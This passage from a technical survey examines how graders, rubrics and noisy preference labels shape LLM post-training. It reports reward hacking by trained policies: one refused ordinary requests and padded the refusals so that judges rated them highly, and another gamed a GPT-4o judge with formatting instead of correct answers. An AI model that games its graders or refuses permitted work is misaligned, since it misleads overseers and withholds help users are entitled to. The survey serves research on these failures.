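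A more accurate judge cannot correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including content such as facts or warnings, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this correlation does not prove that the imbalance caused the decline.

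Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy answer with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it came closest to its value with the rubric within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. GPT-4o mini's scores gave no such signal, because they were at or near their highest when training ended.

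### When the trusted grader is wrong too

Checking a policy with a trusted grader only works if the policy's tricks don't also fool that grader. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran into this problem while comparing judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the trusted grader, had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller judges on those scores. The reasoning judges also learned from the trusted grader's written reasoning. Each judge then trained policies based on three different models for up to 1,200 steps.

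| Training judge | Agreement with trusted grader | Trusted grader's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning learned without examples | 0.851 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning learned from trusted grader | 0.859 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from trusted grader | 0.893 | Keeps rising |

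The agreement figures, which are Krippendorff's alpha on 738 answers that the judges had not seen, did not predict which policies would do well. The judge with the highest agreement produced policies that exploited it, while a much smaller judge with lower agreement produced policies that the trusted grader rated highly. Among judges without reasoning, larger ones only postponed the decline, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

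The Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with reasoning judges learned to mislead the trusted grader by refusing ordinary requests and adding text that made the refusal look like the right response. Its scores rose slowly at first, then very quickly once it found this strategy, and the reasoning judges seemed to have solved the problem until the researchers read the outputs. All of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected used the strategy. The researchers rewrote the trusted grader's instructions several times to describe the trick, but it still gave the outputs high scores.

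The training judges had learned from the trusted grader's reasoning, so they may have inherited some of its weaknesses. That can't be the whole explanation, because the outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

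## What do mistaken or conflicting human labels do to preference training?

Random mistakes in human labels shrink the score differences that a reward model learns, but with enough data they don't change its ranking of outputs. Raters who apply different standards can change the ranking even if none of them makes a mistake. Both effects carry over to any policy trained on the reward model's scores or directly on the labels.

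### Where the labels enter

Each label records that a rater preferred one output, $y_w$, to another, $y_l$. The formula given earlier for reward models is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one output is $\sigma$ of the difference in scores. A reward model learns its scores by minimising $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, which is small when the preferred output scores much higher.

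DPO skips the reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and rearranges it to express the reward in terms of that policy:

$$r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$$

Both outputs answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The gap between the two rewards becomes

$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

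and DPO trains the policy to minimise $-\log\sigma(m)$. The label's only role is to decide which output counts as $y_w$. A flipped label reverses the sign of $m$, and training then makes the worse output more likely.

The push on $m$ has size $\sigma(-m)$, which is near 0 when the policy strongly agrees with a label and near 1 when it strongly disagrees. As Wang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), mislabelled pairs are often the ones the policy disagrees with, so DPO pushes hardest on some of the labels it should ignore.

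### Random flips shrink the gaps

Suppose people prefer the first of two outputs with probability $s$, and each label flips with probability $e$, whatever the pair. The first output wins in the data either because people preferred it and the label survived, or because they preferred the other and the label flipped. The observed preference is therefore

$$(1-e)s + e(1-s) = e + (1-2e)s$$

The factor $1-2e$ is the $J$ of the earlier discussion of right-or-wrong rewards, with both error rates equal to $e$. With plenty of labels for a pair, the learned gap is the logarithm of the observed odds. At a flip rate of 20%:

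| True gap | True preference | Observed preference | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 79.9% | 1.38 |

Flips multiply small gaps by about $1-2e$, here 0.6. Large gaps can't exceed $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$, or 1.39, because even the clearest winner loses 20% of its recorded comparisons. The better output stays ahead as long as $e$ is below 0.5, so the policy moves in the right direction but not as far. With a KL weight of 1, a gap of 2 should multiply the better output's odds against the worse one by 7.4, but the shrunken gap multiplies them by only 2.7. GRPO divides by the group's spread, which would undo the shrinkage if it were uniform, but flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones.

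### Losses that allow for flips

Mitchell proposed an early correction, conservative DPO (cDPO), in 2023. It uses label smoothing, which treats every label as only probably right. Write $L(w,l)$ for the DPO loss with the label as recorded and $L(l,w)$ for the loss with the label reversed. cDPO minimises

$$(1-e)\,L(w,l) + e\,L(l,w)$$

Smoothing keeps the policy from becoming too certain of any one label, since the loss on a single pair is lowest at $\sigma(m) = 1-e$. It doesn't undo the shrinkage, because on average it has the same effect as a second round of flips. At 20%, the flips in the data reduce a true gap of 2 to 0.99, and smoothing reduces it further to 0.56.

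Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it. Their robust DPO (rDPO) minimises

$$\frac{(1-e)\,L(w,l) - e\,L(l,w)}{1-2e}$$

The loss is unbiased in the sense that its average over the random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels, because the reversed terms cancel.

The division by $1-2e$ makes rDPO unstable as $e$ approaches 0.5. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that its push on $m$ equals DPO's push plus $e/(1-2e)$. DPO's push never exceeds 1, while the added term is 0.33 at a flip rate of 20%, 2 at 40% and 24.5 at 49%. Wrong labels get this extra push as well as right ones, so the policy learns only from the small surplus of right ones. Their bounds imply that rDPO needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels as DPO needs with clean data, which is 2.8 times as many at 20%, 25 times at 40% and 2,500 times at 49%.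 When a pair has only one label, the subtracted term also lets the loss on that pair fall without limit as $m$ grows, so the policy can keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain of a wrong label.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by putting the flip formula inside the logarithm. Apart from a constant, their loss (UDPO) is

$$-\log\big(e + (1-2e)\,\sigma(m)\big)$$

which has a lower limit. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered the same expression and moved on because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. With enough data, however, the two losses have their minimum at the same gap. UDPO's push fades to zero on pairs where the policy strongly contradicts the label. That protects the policy from mislabelled pairs, but a policy that is confidently wrong will ignore correct labels too.

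All three losses need a flip rate, which developers rarely know. Wang and colleagues prove that guessing too high does not harm UDPO, but they assume that every true preference is certain. If 80% of people prefer one output to another and no labels are flipped, guessing a flip rate of 20% drives the learned gap towards infinity.

### Experiments with flipped labels

rDPO did well in its first tests. In 2024 Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences and scored the results from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps, DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels. With flipped labels, DPO scored 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner and flipped labels at a known rate, so the data closely matched the theory's assumptions.

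Wang and colleagues used newer models and real human comparisons. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the trained Llama-3.2-3B to the model it started from, after the team flipped none, 20% or 40% of the labels. The Dr. DPO method guards against the worst case within a range of possible noise.

| Loss | Dialogue: 0% / 20% / 40% | Summaries: 0% / 20% / 40% |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 |
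| cDPO | 85.3 / 80.2 / 70.9 | 69.6 / 61.0 / 57.0 |
| rDPO | 88.0 / 89.3 / 84.4 | 85.9 / 83.5 / 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 / 88.2 / 81.6 | 86.8 / 84.3 / 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 / 90.4 / 85.6 | 86.3 / 85.3 / 77.2 |

With 40% added label flips, plain DPO still improved on the starting model, as the algebra predicts. On summaries, rDPO had most of its advantage even without added flips. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in the original labels, but rDPO also makes every update larger, which could account for part of the gain.

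Reward models lost accuracy in a similar way. When an ordinary reward model picked the best of 20 dialogue responses, its choice beat the starting model's default response 80.0% of the time with no added label flips and 69.7% of the time with 40% of labels flipped. The reward-model version of UDPO raised these win rates to 81.4% and 72.6%.

Two methods from 2026 try to find the flipped labels instead of correcting for an average flip rate. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the policy's own gap $m$, standardised over recent pairs, to give each pair three weights, for a correct label, a flipped label and a tie. The loss then mixes ordinary DPO, reversed DPO and a term that keeps the gap small. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO; Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) leaves every label that the policy agrees with at full weight and reduces the weight of labels the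 policy clearly contradicts. It can also reverse a label completely.

Luo and colleagues tested the methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with about 20,000 comparisons and averaged the results of three runs. A reward model compared each trained model's responses with those of a model trained by DPO on unflipped labels. The scores are win rates, so 50 means the two models were equally good.

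| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO, true rate given | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO, true rate given | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO did no worse as more labels were flipped, probably because both restrain the policy in some way that helps on this benchmark whatever the labels. Both also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. Their ability to find flipped pairs doesn't explain the result. PLC-DPO made 10%, 20% and 30% of its correction on flipped pairs at the three flip rates, exactly what random corrections would give. RW-DPO made 26–51% of its correction on flipped pairs, yet its win rates were about the same as PLC-DPO's. In a separate test, Cho and colleagues found that PLC-DPO gave a flipped pair a higher flip weight than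 an unflipped one about 73% of the time, so its ability to find flips may depend on the model and on which pairs are flipped.

There is also a limit on how well any method can detect flipped labels. Suppose a developer knows the true gap for every pair and thinks each label is equally likely to be flipped or not. Luo and colleagues prove that the best possible guess about whether a label was flipped, based on that label alone, is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the true gap and $e$ is here the base of natural logarithms. The error rate is 12% for a gap of 2 and 38% for a gap of 0.5. These errors are unavoidable because a flipped label looks the same as one from a rater who really preferred the less popular output. Identifying every flip among 20,000 pairs would require gaps of about 10, which almost no human preference reaches.

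### Flips that depend on the pair

Raters' mistakes are rarely spread as evenly as those in these experiments. Suppose the shorter output is better in 30% of pairs, and tired raters wrongly choose the longer one in two thirds of those pairs but make no other mistakes. Only 20% of all labels are wrong, but the reward model learns that longer is better, and a policy can exploit that systematic error.

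Corrections based on an average error rate help little when label errors depend on features of the data, and they can do harm. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on human comparisons, with labels flipped at rates that depended on length. Once the overall flip rate reached 20%, Dr. DPO predicted held-out preferences less accurately than plain DPO. In simulations, Luo and colleagues tied flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference and measured how far the learned direction of preference was from the true one. The error was about 0.15 with correct labels. DPO's error rose to 0.38 with random flips and 0.59 with feature-dependent flips. The best method they tested still had an error of 0.57 with feature-dependent flips.

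*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) fits a second model that predicts, from features such as length, the chance that each pair's label is flipped. This can work if the developer chooses the right features. But if people really do prefer longer answers, the second model may wrongly predict that labels favoring those answers are flipped.

### Raters who disagree without being wrong

*PORT* (2026) cites estimates that 20–40% of the labels in commonly used preference datasets are wrong. The rater agreement rates given earlier would imply flip rates of about 16% and 25% if every disagreement came from raters independently making mistakes about a single true answer. But raters sometimes disagree because they want different things, and then there is no single true answer.

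In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was and which instructions the rater followed. They prove that a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks outputs by Borda count, a score from voting theory that here is the average probability that an output beats another output. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any output any score.

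Suppose A and B from the running example are two equally common types of rater. Both always choose the output they score higher and toss a coin when scores tie. A gives 8 to both P (hedged, correct) and Q (plain, correct), and 3 to W (confident, wrong). B gives 1 to P, 3 to Q and 5 to W. The table shows how often raters choose the output in each row over the one in each column.

| | Against P | Against Q | Against W | Sum | Average score |
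|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.75 | – | 0.5 | 1.25 | 5.5 |
| W | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| P | – | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 4.5 |

The wrong answer W ranks above the correct answer P, although P has the higher average score. The two graders' rankings gave the same order earlier, because comparisons, like rankings, discard the sizes of the gaps. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives scores of 0.34 for Q, 0 for W and −0.34 for P. P and W split their direct comparisons evenly, so W ranks higher only because P does worse against Q than W does. Without Q in the data, P and W would tie. The ranking therefore depends partly on which outputs the developer collected.

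Random flips don't have this effect. If every label flips at rate $e$, an average win rate of $b$ becomes $e + (1-2e)b$, which leaves the order unchanged. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the ranking agrees with the average score if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output. The two can disagree when some outputs divide raters more than others.

More data doesn't solve the problem. If B's scores were ten times larger, W would have the highest average instead of Q, but every label would stay the same. A method that uses only anonymous comparisons can't distinguish these two cases, so it can't always recover the ranking by average score. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) states a similar impossibility result, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO's policy also follows the Borda count.

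Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, the US government's aid for low-income students. Pooled labels would teach the assistant to leave the grants out, which would greatly harm the few users who need them. But ignoring how strongly people feel also limits the influence of those with extreme views. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. Raters who understand the rule can still manipulate the result by choosing how to label and which comparisons to provide, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes.

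### Alternatives to pooling

One way to handle conflicting labels is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each output instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues train the model to predict either a mean and a variance or a probability for each of several possible scores. Outputs that raters disagree about get a wide distribution, and a cautious developer can use a low percentile of that distribution as the reward.

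They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, where half the labels record which response is more helpful and half record which is more harmless. They measured how often each reward model preferred the harmful response to a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model | Labels | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
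|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score probabilities, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score probabilities, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement in preventing jailbreaks came from using the low percentile of the predicted distribution, not from predicting a distribution alone. Using the low percentile penalises any output that raters disagree about, including one that a minority badly needs. The experiment also did not include training a policy on the reward models.

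A second approach models different rewards for different raters. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to infer a rater's type from several of that rater's labels. The reward model and the policy both take this type as an input. On two language tasks, this method predicted preferences 10–25% more accurately than earlier methods. It requires several labels from each rater, and later from each user. Comparisons also don't fix the scale of a rater's rewards, so one type of rater can dominate training unless the developer limits the scores.

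Personalised rewards have no common standard, which is a problem if some raters are simply wrong. A policy will give confident wrong answers to any user it identifies as the same type as those raters. An apparent difference in values may also be carelessness. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the more inconsistent a rater's answers were, the less harmful that rater judged outputs to be on average (a correlation of −0.65). A method that groups raters by their labels could put these inconsistent raters in a group that appears to tolerate harm.

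Developers can instead keep a single policy and protect whichever group it serves worst. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method of this kind, among attempts to account for diverse preferences. As the earlier example of a worst-case target showed, the result depends heavily on each grader's scale. Comparisons supply no common scale, but win rates against the starting policy do. If that policy writes P, Q and W equally often, always writing Q gives a win rate of 67% with A and 50% with B. Writing Q 80% of the time and W 20% is best for the worse-off group and gives 57% with both. Compared with always writing Q, this lowers the win rate with A's raters by ten points, raises it with B's by seven, and makes a fifth of the answers wrong. The method protects a small group equally whether its labels are mistaken or reflect a real need.

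The simplest response is to discard disputed pairs. Filtered DPO, as *PORT* describes it, scores each pair with an existing reward model and drops those whose gap is too small. Cho and colleagues argue that this loses information when a label is merely flipped, since the pair would still be useful with its label reversed. The tie term in their method, PLC-DPO, keeps disputed pairs but discourages the policy from strongly favouring either output. When they replaced 30% of the training pairs with pairs of equal quality, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same data. However, the tie term responded only weakly to real disagreement, with an average weight of 0.081 for pairs on which human raters were unanimous and 0.090 for pairs on which they diverged.

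Filtering does the most damage when the disagreement is real. A and B contradict each other on both pairs that include W. If a developer removes those pairs, only the comparison between P and Q remains, and the reward model learns nothing about whether a confident wrong answer is better or worse than a correct one.

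## Does switching graders during training give a better policy?

Switching graders has improved policies mainly when one grader was more accurate than the others, or when developers retrained the grader on the policy's latest outputs. When the graders were similarly good, alternating between them sometimes worked better than combining their scores and sometimes worse.

### Alternating between rewards

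Researchers in text generation were already alternating rewards in 2018. *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation* (Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2024) cites an early example by Pasunuru and Bansal, who trained a summarisation model with one reward for covering the important points and another for saying only what the source supports.

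In 2020 Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal replaced the fixed order with a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results which ones pay off. Their method, DORB, picks one reward for each stage of training using a bandit called Exp3. With $N$ rewards, Exp3 picks reward $i$ with probability $p_i$ and then updates that reward's weight $a_i$:

$$p_i = (1-\gamma)\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j} + \frac{\gamma}{N}, \qquad a_i \leftarrow a_i\,\exp\Big(\frac{\gamma u}{N p_i}\Big)$$

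Here $u$ is the payoff, based on the policy's score on validation data after the stage, and $\gamma$ is the share of choices made at random. Dividing by $p_i$ gives extra credit to rewards the bandit rarely tries. According to Min and colleagues, DORB improved overall results on two tasks, describing data in words and writing questions.

It did less well in their own study. They trained a small language model, T5-base, to write counsellors' "reflections", which are replies that restate what a client has said. Three automatic graders scored each reflection's quality, fluency and coherence. One version of training switched to the next grader every 20 steps, while another added all three scores with equal weights at every step. The table shows how much each score changed from its level before reinforcement learning, averaged over five runs.

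| Method | Reflection quality | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step turns | −5.0% | +11.4% | +5.5% |
| DORB | −3.0% | +9.5% | +5.4% |
| Equal weighted sum | +4.5% | +8.1% | +5.4% |
| Weighted sum, bandit adjusts the weights | +7.8% | +7.0% | +5.0% |

Taking turns produced more fluency but worse reflections. The policy also repeated more of the client's own words, which none of the graders penalised. Two counselling experts rated 100 outputs from one run of DORB and one of the equal weighted sum, among other methods. They gave DORB lower marks for both reflection (25.3 out of 100, compared with 28.3) and fluency (55.9, compared with 60.3), although the DORB run had the higher automatic fluency score. Part of the gain in fluency may therefore reflect the grader's errors.

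The gap between 20-step turns and the weighted sum is surprising, because training with short turns should push the policy towards the average reward. The training algorithm subtracts the mean score without dividing by the spread, so 60 steps of switching between graders should have about the same effect as 60 steps on the weighted sum, unless the policy changes substantially during a turn. Tests with shorter turns would show whether 20 steps was too long.

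### Choosing a reward model for each batch

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, used a bandit to choose among four reward models that had the same general purpose but different strengths. For each batch of 16 prompts, the policy wrote 30 responses per prompt and the chosen reward model scored them. The policy then trained with DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring responses. The bandit, LinUCB, chose the reward model $k$ with the highest value of

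$$c^\top\theta_k + \alpha\sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1}c}$$

where $c$ is a list of numbers that represents the batch's prompts. The first term is the payoff that the bandit predicts for reward model $k$ on such prompts. The second is a bonus for reward models that it has rarely tried on similar prompts.

The table shows average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks for two policies.

| How training used the reward models | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
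|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 71.83% | 56.22% |
| Highest-ranked reward model only | 74.87% | 59.30% |
| One at random for each batch | 74.74% | 58.32% |
| One after another in a fixed order | 74.95% | 58.79% |
| Average of all four scores | 73.65% | 57.22% |
| Only the pairs with the most agreement | 75.41% | 59.09% |
| LASeR | 76.32% | 60.74% |

For Llama, LASeR beat the reward model with the best leaderboard rank by 1.45 percentage points, the fixed order by 1.37 and the average of the scores by 2.67. On general chat requests, a judge preferred its responses to those of the same three alternatives 56%, 71% and 73% of the time. Most of the figures come from single runs, but LASeR's lead on average accuracy held when it and its two strongest competitors were rerun on the reasoning tasks with five seeds.

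The bandit's reward is the negative of the policy's training loss after the update, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The bandit therefore favours reward models whose preferences the policy learns easily, whether or not those preferences are correct. At the start of each round, the policy is identical to the reference model that DPO compares it with, so the DPO part of the loss is the same for every reward model until training changes the policy. For reasoning tasks, the loss also includes a term that is low when the policy already assigns high probability to the preferred responses.

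Nguyen and colleagues argue that informative and consistent rankings are easier to learn. That is a good reason to avoid a reward model that scores at random, but a consistent preference for long or neatly formatted answers is easy to learn too. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the bandit could wrongly favour a reward model built from the same language model as the policy.

Basing the payoff on whether the preferred answers were correct more often than the rejected ones lowered Llama's average accuracy to 73.87%, below the result from choosing reward models at random. This is hard to explain if the bandit works by finding the most accurate reward model. Two other results suggest that exactly how the reward model is chosen matters little on these benchmarks. A bandit that ignored the prompts reached 76.39%, and one that had learned on chat requests and stayed fixed during reasoning training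 reached 76.24%. Much of the gain may come from using the stronger reward models more often. Mixing reward models probably also helped, because the best of the four used alone, which was not the one ranked highest on the leaderboard, reached only 75.13%.

### Random rotation and averaging at equal cost

None of these studies compares random rotation with a fixed average of the same graders at equal compute. LASeR comes closest, comparing a reward model picked at random with the average of all four. Random choice scored 1.1 points higher with both policies. But Nguyen and colleagues trained each method until it stopped improving, which took 25 rounds for random choice and ten for averaging.

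The two methods also handled scale differently. The averages used raw scores, so the reward model with the widest range had the most influence. Random choice used only one model's ranking for each pair. Selecting the pairs on which the reward models agreed most worked better than either method, and it doesn't depend on scale in this way. Averaging may therefore have done worse than random choice because the scores weren't normalised.

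In theory, either approach could be better at equal cost. Without normalisation by the group's spread, both push the policy in the same average direction, so the question is which gives less noisy updates. Suppose $K$ graders' scores have equal variance, and any two graders' scores have correlation $\rho$. The average of all $K$ scores then has $(1+(K-1)\rho)/K$ times the variance of one score. Scoring each output once costs less, however, so the same budget pays for more outputs. If producing an output and learning from it costs $g$ times as much as one score, random rotation gives the less noisy update when

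$$g < \frac{K\rho}{1-\rho}$$

With four graders and a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, rotation is better if generating an output takes less compute than scoring it four times; if it takes more, averaging is better. When graders tend to disagree, as A and B do in the running example, $\rho$ is negative and averaging is always less noisy. The calculation assumes a fresh random grader for each output. If one grader scores a whole batch, rotation is noisier than calculated.

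### Alternating a flawed grader with a trusted one

Switching graders can help more when one of them is reliable. In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, Egashira and colleagues also trained policies with a flawed checker at most steps and a perfect one at regular intervals. When the flaw would otherwise have caused a plateau, using the perfect checker at one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. When the flaw was accepting any output that contained "python", using the perfect checker at one step in ten only slowed the collapse slightly, but using it at every second step prevented it.

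In most cases the policy kept the habit that the flawed checker rewarded, even when its accuracy recovered. The reason is clear from the scores for an error such as accepting any output that contains "Certainly":

| Output | Flawed checker | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the word | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, without the word | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, with the word | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, without the word | 0 | 0 |

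The word doesn't change a correct answer's score. It raises a wrong answer's score under the flawed checker and has no effect under the perfect one, so the policy never gains by dropping the word. Once every output contains the word, the flawed checker gives them all a score of 1, and the policy learns only from the perfect checker, which rewards correct arithmetic with or without the word.

This also means that the flawed steps eventually contribute nothing. With one perfect step in ten, the policy keeps learning arithmetic from only about 50 of the 500 steps. A useful comparison would be training on those 50 steps alone, which might have worked as well. If the habit itself is a problem, developers need a grader that penalises it directly, because a trusted grader that checks only correctness won't remove it.

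"Python" is different because outputs containing it were usually wrong, so the perfect checker did discourage the habit. But when the perfect checker is used at one step in ten, the habit still gets an average reward of 0.9, more than the roughly 0.86 that Qwen could get by doing the sums. When the perfect checker is used at every second step, the habit gets only 0.5.

When the switch happens probably matters too. The collapsed policies answered correctly 0.6% and 2% of the time. In groups of four answers, only about 2% and 8% of groups would then contain a correct one, and the policy would learn nothing from the rest, even with a perfect grader. The switch to a trusted grader therefore has to happen while the policy still writes some correct answers.

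### Using whichever grader finishes first

Milikic and colleagues' proof-writing system switches graders to save time. Lean, the exact proof checker, took about 420 seconds of a 1,050-second training step to score a batch of 1,024 proofs. Using the learned evaluator's predictions for unfinished checks cut the scoring time to about 90 seconds.

The researchers compared this with using Lean alone, including a version that limited each proof check to 13 seconds so that scoring also took 90 seconds. The table shows the share of 488 competition problems that the policy solved after one pass through the training data.

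| Source of rewards | Solved on first attempt | Solved within 32 attempts | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 53.8% | 72.8% | |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 s |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 s |
| Lean and two-stage evaluator | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 s |
| Two-stage evaluator alone | 59.0% | 70.7% | – |
| Lean and single 8B classifier | 57.6% | 70.3% | – |
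| Lean and small classifier | 48.4% | 63.1% | – |

Switching between Lean and the two-stage evaluator gave about the same first-attempt result as Lean alone in 31% less time. A second run gave similar scores (62.7% and 72.1%). Lean's verdicts clearly helped, since training with the two-stage evaluator alone gave a first-attempt result 3.2 points lower. But they couldn't make up for the errors of the small classifier, which soon accepted almost every invalid proof. Switching between Lean and that classifier left the policy worse than before training, even though Lean supplied roughly a third of the verdicts.

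This fits the results with the flawed arithmetic checker, where the amount of trusted grading needed in training depended on the other grader's errors. But in the arithmetic experiments a single checker scored the whole group, whereas here a wrongly accepted proof can compete directly with a correctly rejected one in the same group.

The learned evaluator also partly offset a systematic error in Lean's grading, which gave no credit to valid proofs that took more than 60 seconds to check. In a sample of training outputs, about 3.5% of proofs exceeded this limit. With a ten-minute limit, Lean finished checking 797 of these 870 proofs, and 58% of them were valid. The two-stage evaluator had accepted 80% of the valid ones.

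The main run gives little evidence for the earlier concern that a policy could learn to write slow proofs so that the weaker grader scores them. Lean's share of the verdicts was 42.8% at step 25 and 43.7% at step 250. With the small classifier, Lean's share fell from 36.7% to 28.5% and then rose to 33.4%, which could reflect slower proofs or a change in how quickly the classifier finished.

Training the evaluator took roughly 730 hours of GPU time, while each pass of policy training saved about 130. Developers would therefore need about six passes to save more time than the evaluator took to train. Those with many more processors for running Lean would save less per pass.

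### Retraining the reward model between rounds

In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (iterated RLHF), developers collect new preference labels on the policy's latest outputs, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again. They do this to correct the reward model's errors on the kinds of output the policy has learned to produce.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as both the substitute for human raters and the trusted grader. In each round it labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers used the labels to train a much smaller reward model for the policy to learn from.

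In the first round, the policy's trusted score eventually fell below zero as the policy moved far from the original model. By the fourth round, the score no longer fell below zero when the policy restarted from the original model each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained between the training score and the trusted score.

New labels helped even when the reward model trained only on the latest batch, so the gain did not come only from having more data. Training on the labels from all rounds worked better still, which makes sense because a reward model trained only on recent outputs may no longer recognise old mistakes. However, in every round the distributions of the two graders' scores eventually diverged again as the policy moved beyond the outputs that the labels covered.

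Results also depended on where each round started. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting from the original model, continuing from the latest policy, and starting from a blend of the latest policy's parameters and the parameters it had at the start of its round. Restarting was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover from early exploitation of the reward model, and their average trusted score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending brought steady improvement on average but could not rescue the worst runs.

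The researchers attribute the failure to recover partly to falling entropy, which leaves the policy with few alternative responses for a better reward model to reward. Restarting avoids this, but then each policy trains under only one reward model. In the most reliable version of iterated RLHF, the benefit therefore comes from a better final grader rather than from switching graders during training.

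The models were small, and the simulated rater had one fixed set of preferences. With human raters, the standard could also change with a new round of labels, for instance if the developer hired different people or revised the rating instructions.

### Replacing a judge

Developers may also replace a judge because a policy has exploited it. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes such a case, one of 16 training runs that paired each of four models with four reward mixtures. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on factual questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. On a separate set of questions, the share of answers GPT-4o marked correct began to climb around step 400, from about 5% to about 95%.

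A check on 150 questions at the end of training gave a lower figure of 31.3%, but only 6.7% of the answers contained the reference answer. The policy had learned to use headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". Repeating the judgements didn't expose the problem, because GPT-4o gave nearly the same verdicts five times in a row. It was exposed when Su had GPT-4o add similar formatting to the untrained model's answers without changing their content, which raised the share marked correct from 5.3% to 17.3%.

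Su then replaced the judge's long instructions, which included worked examples, with a five-line prompt to check only whether the answer meant the same as the reference. The new judge also ran without random sampling. Su reports no reward hacking in many later runs.

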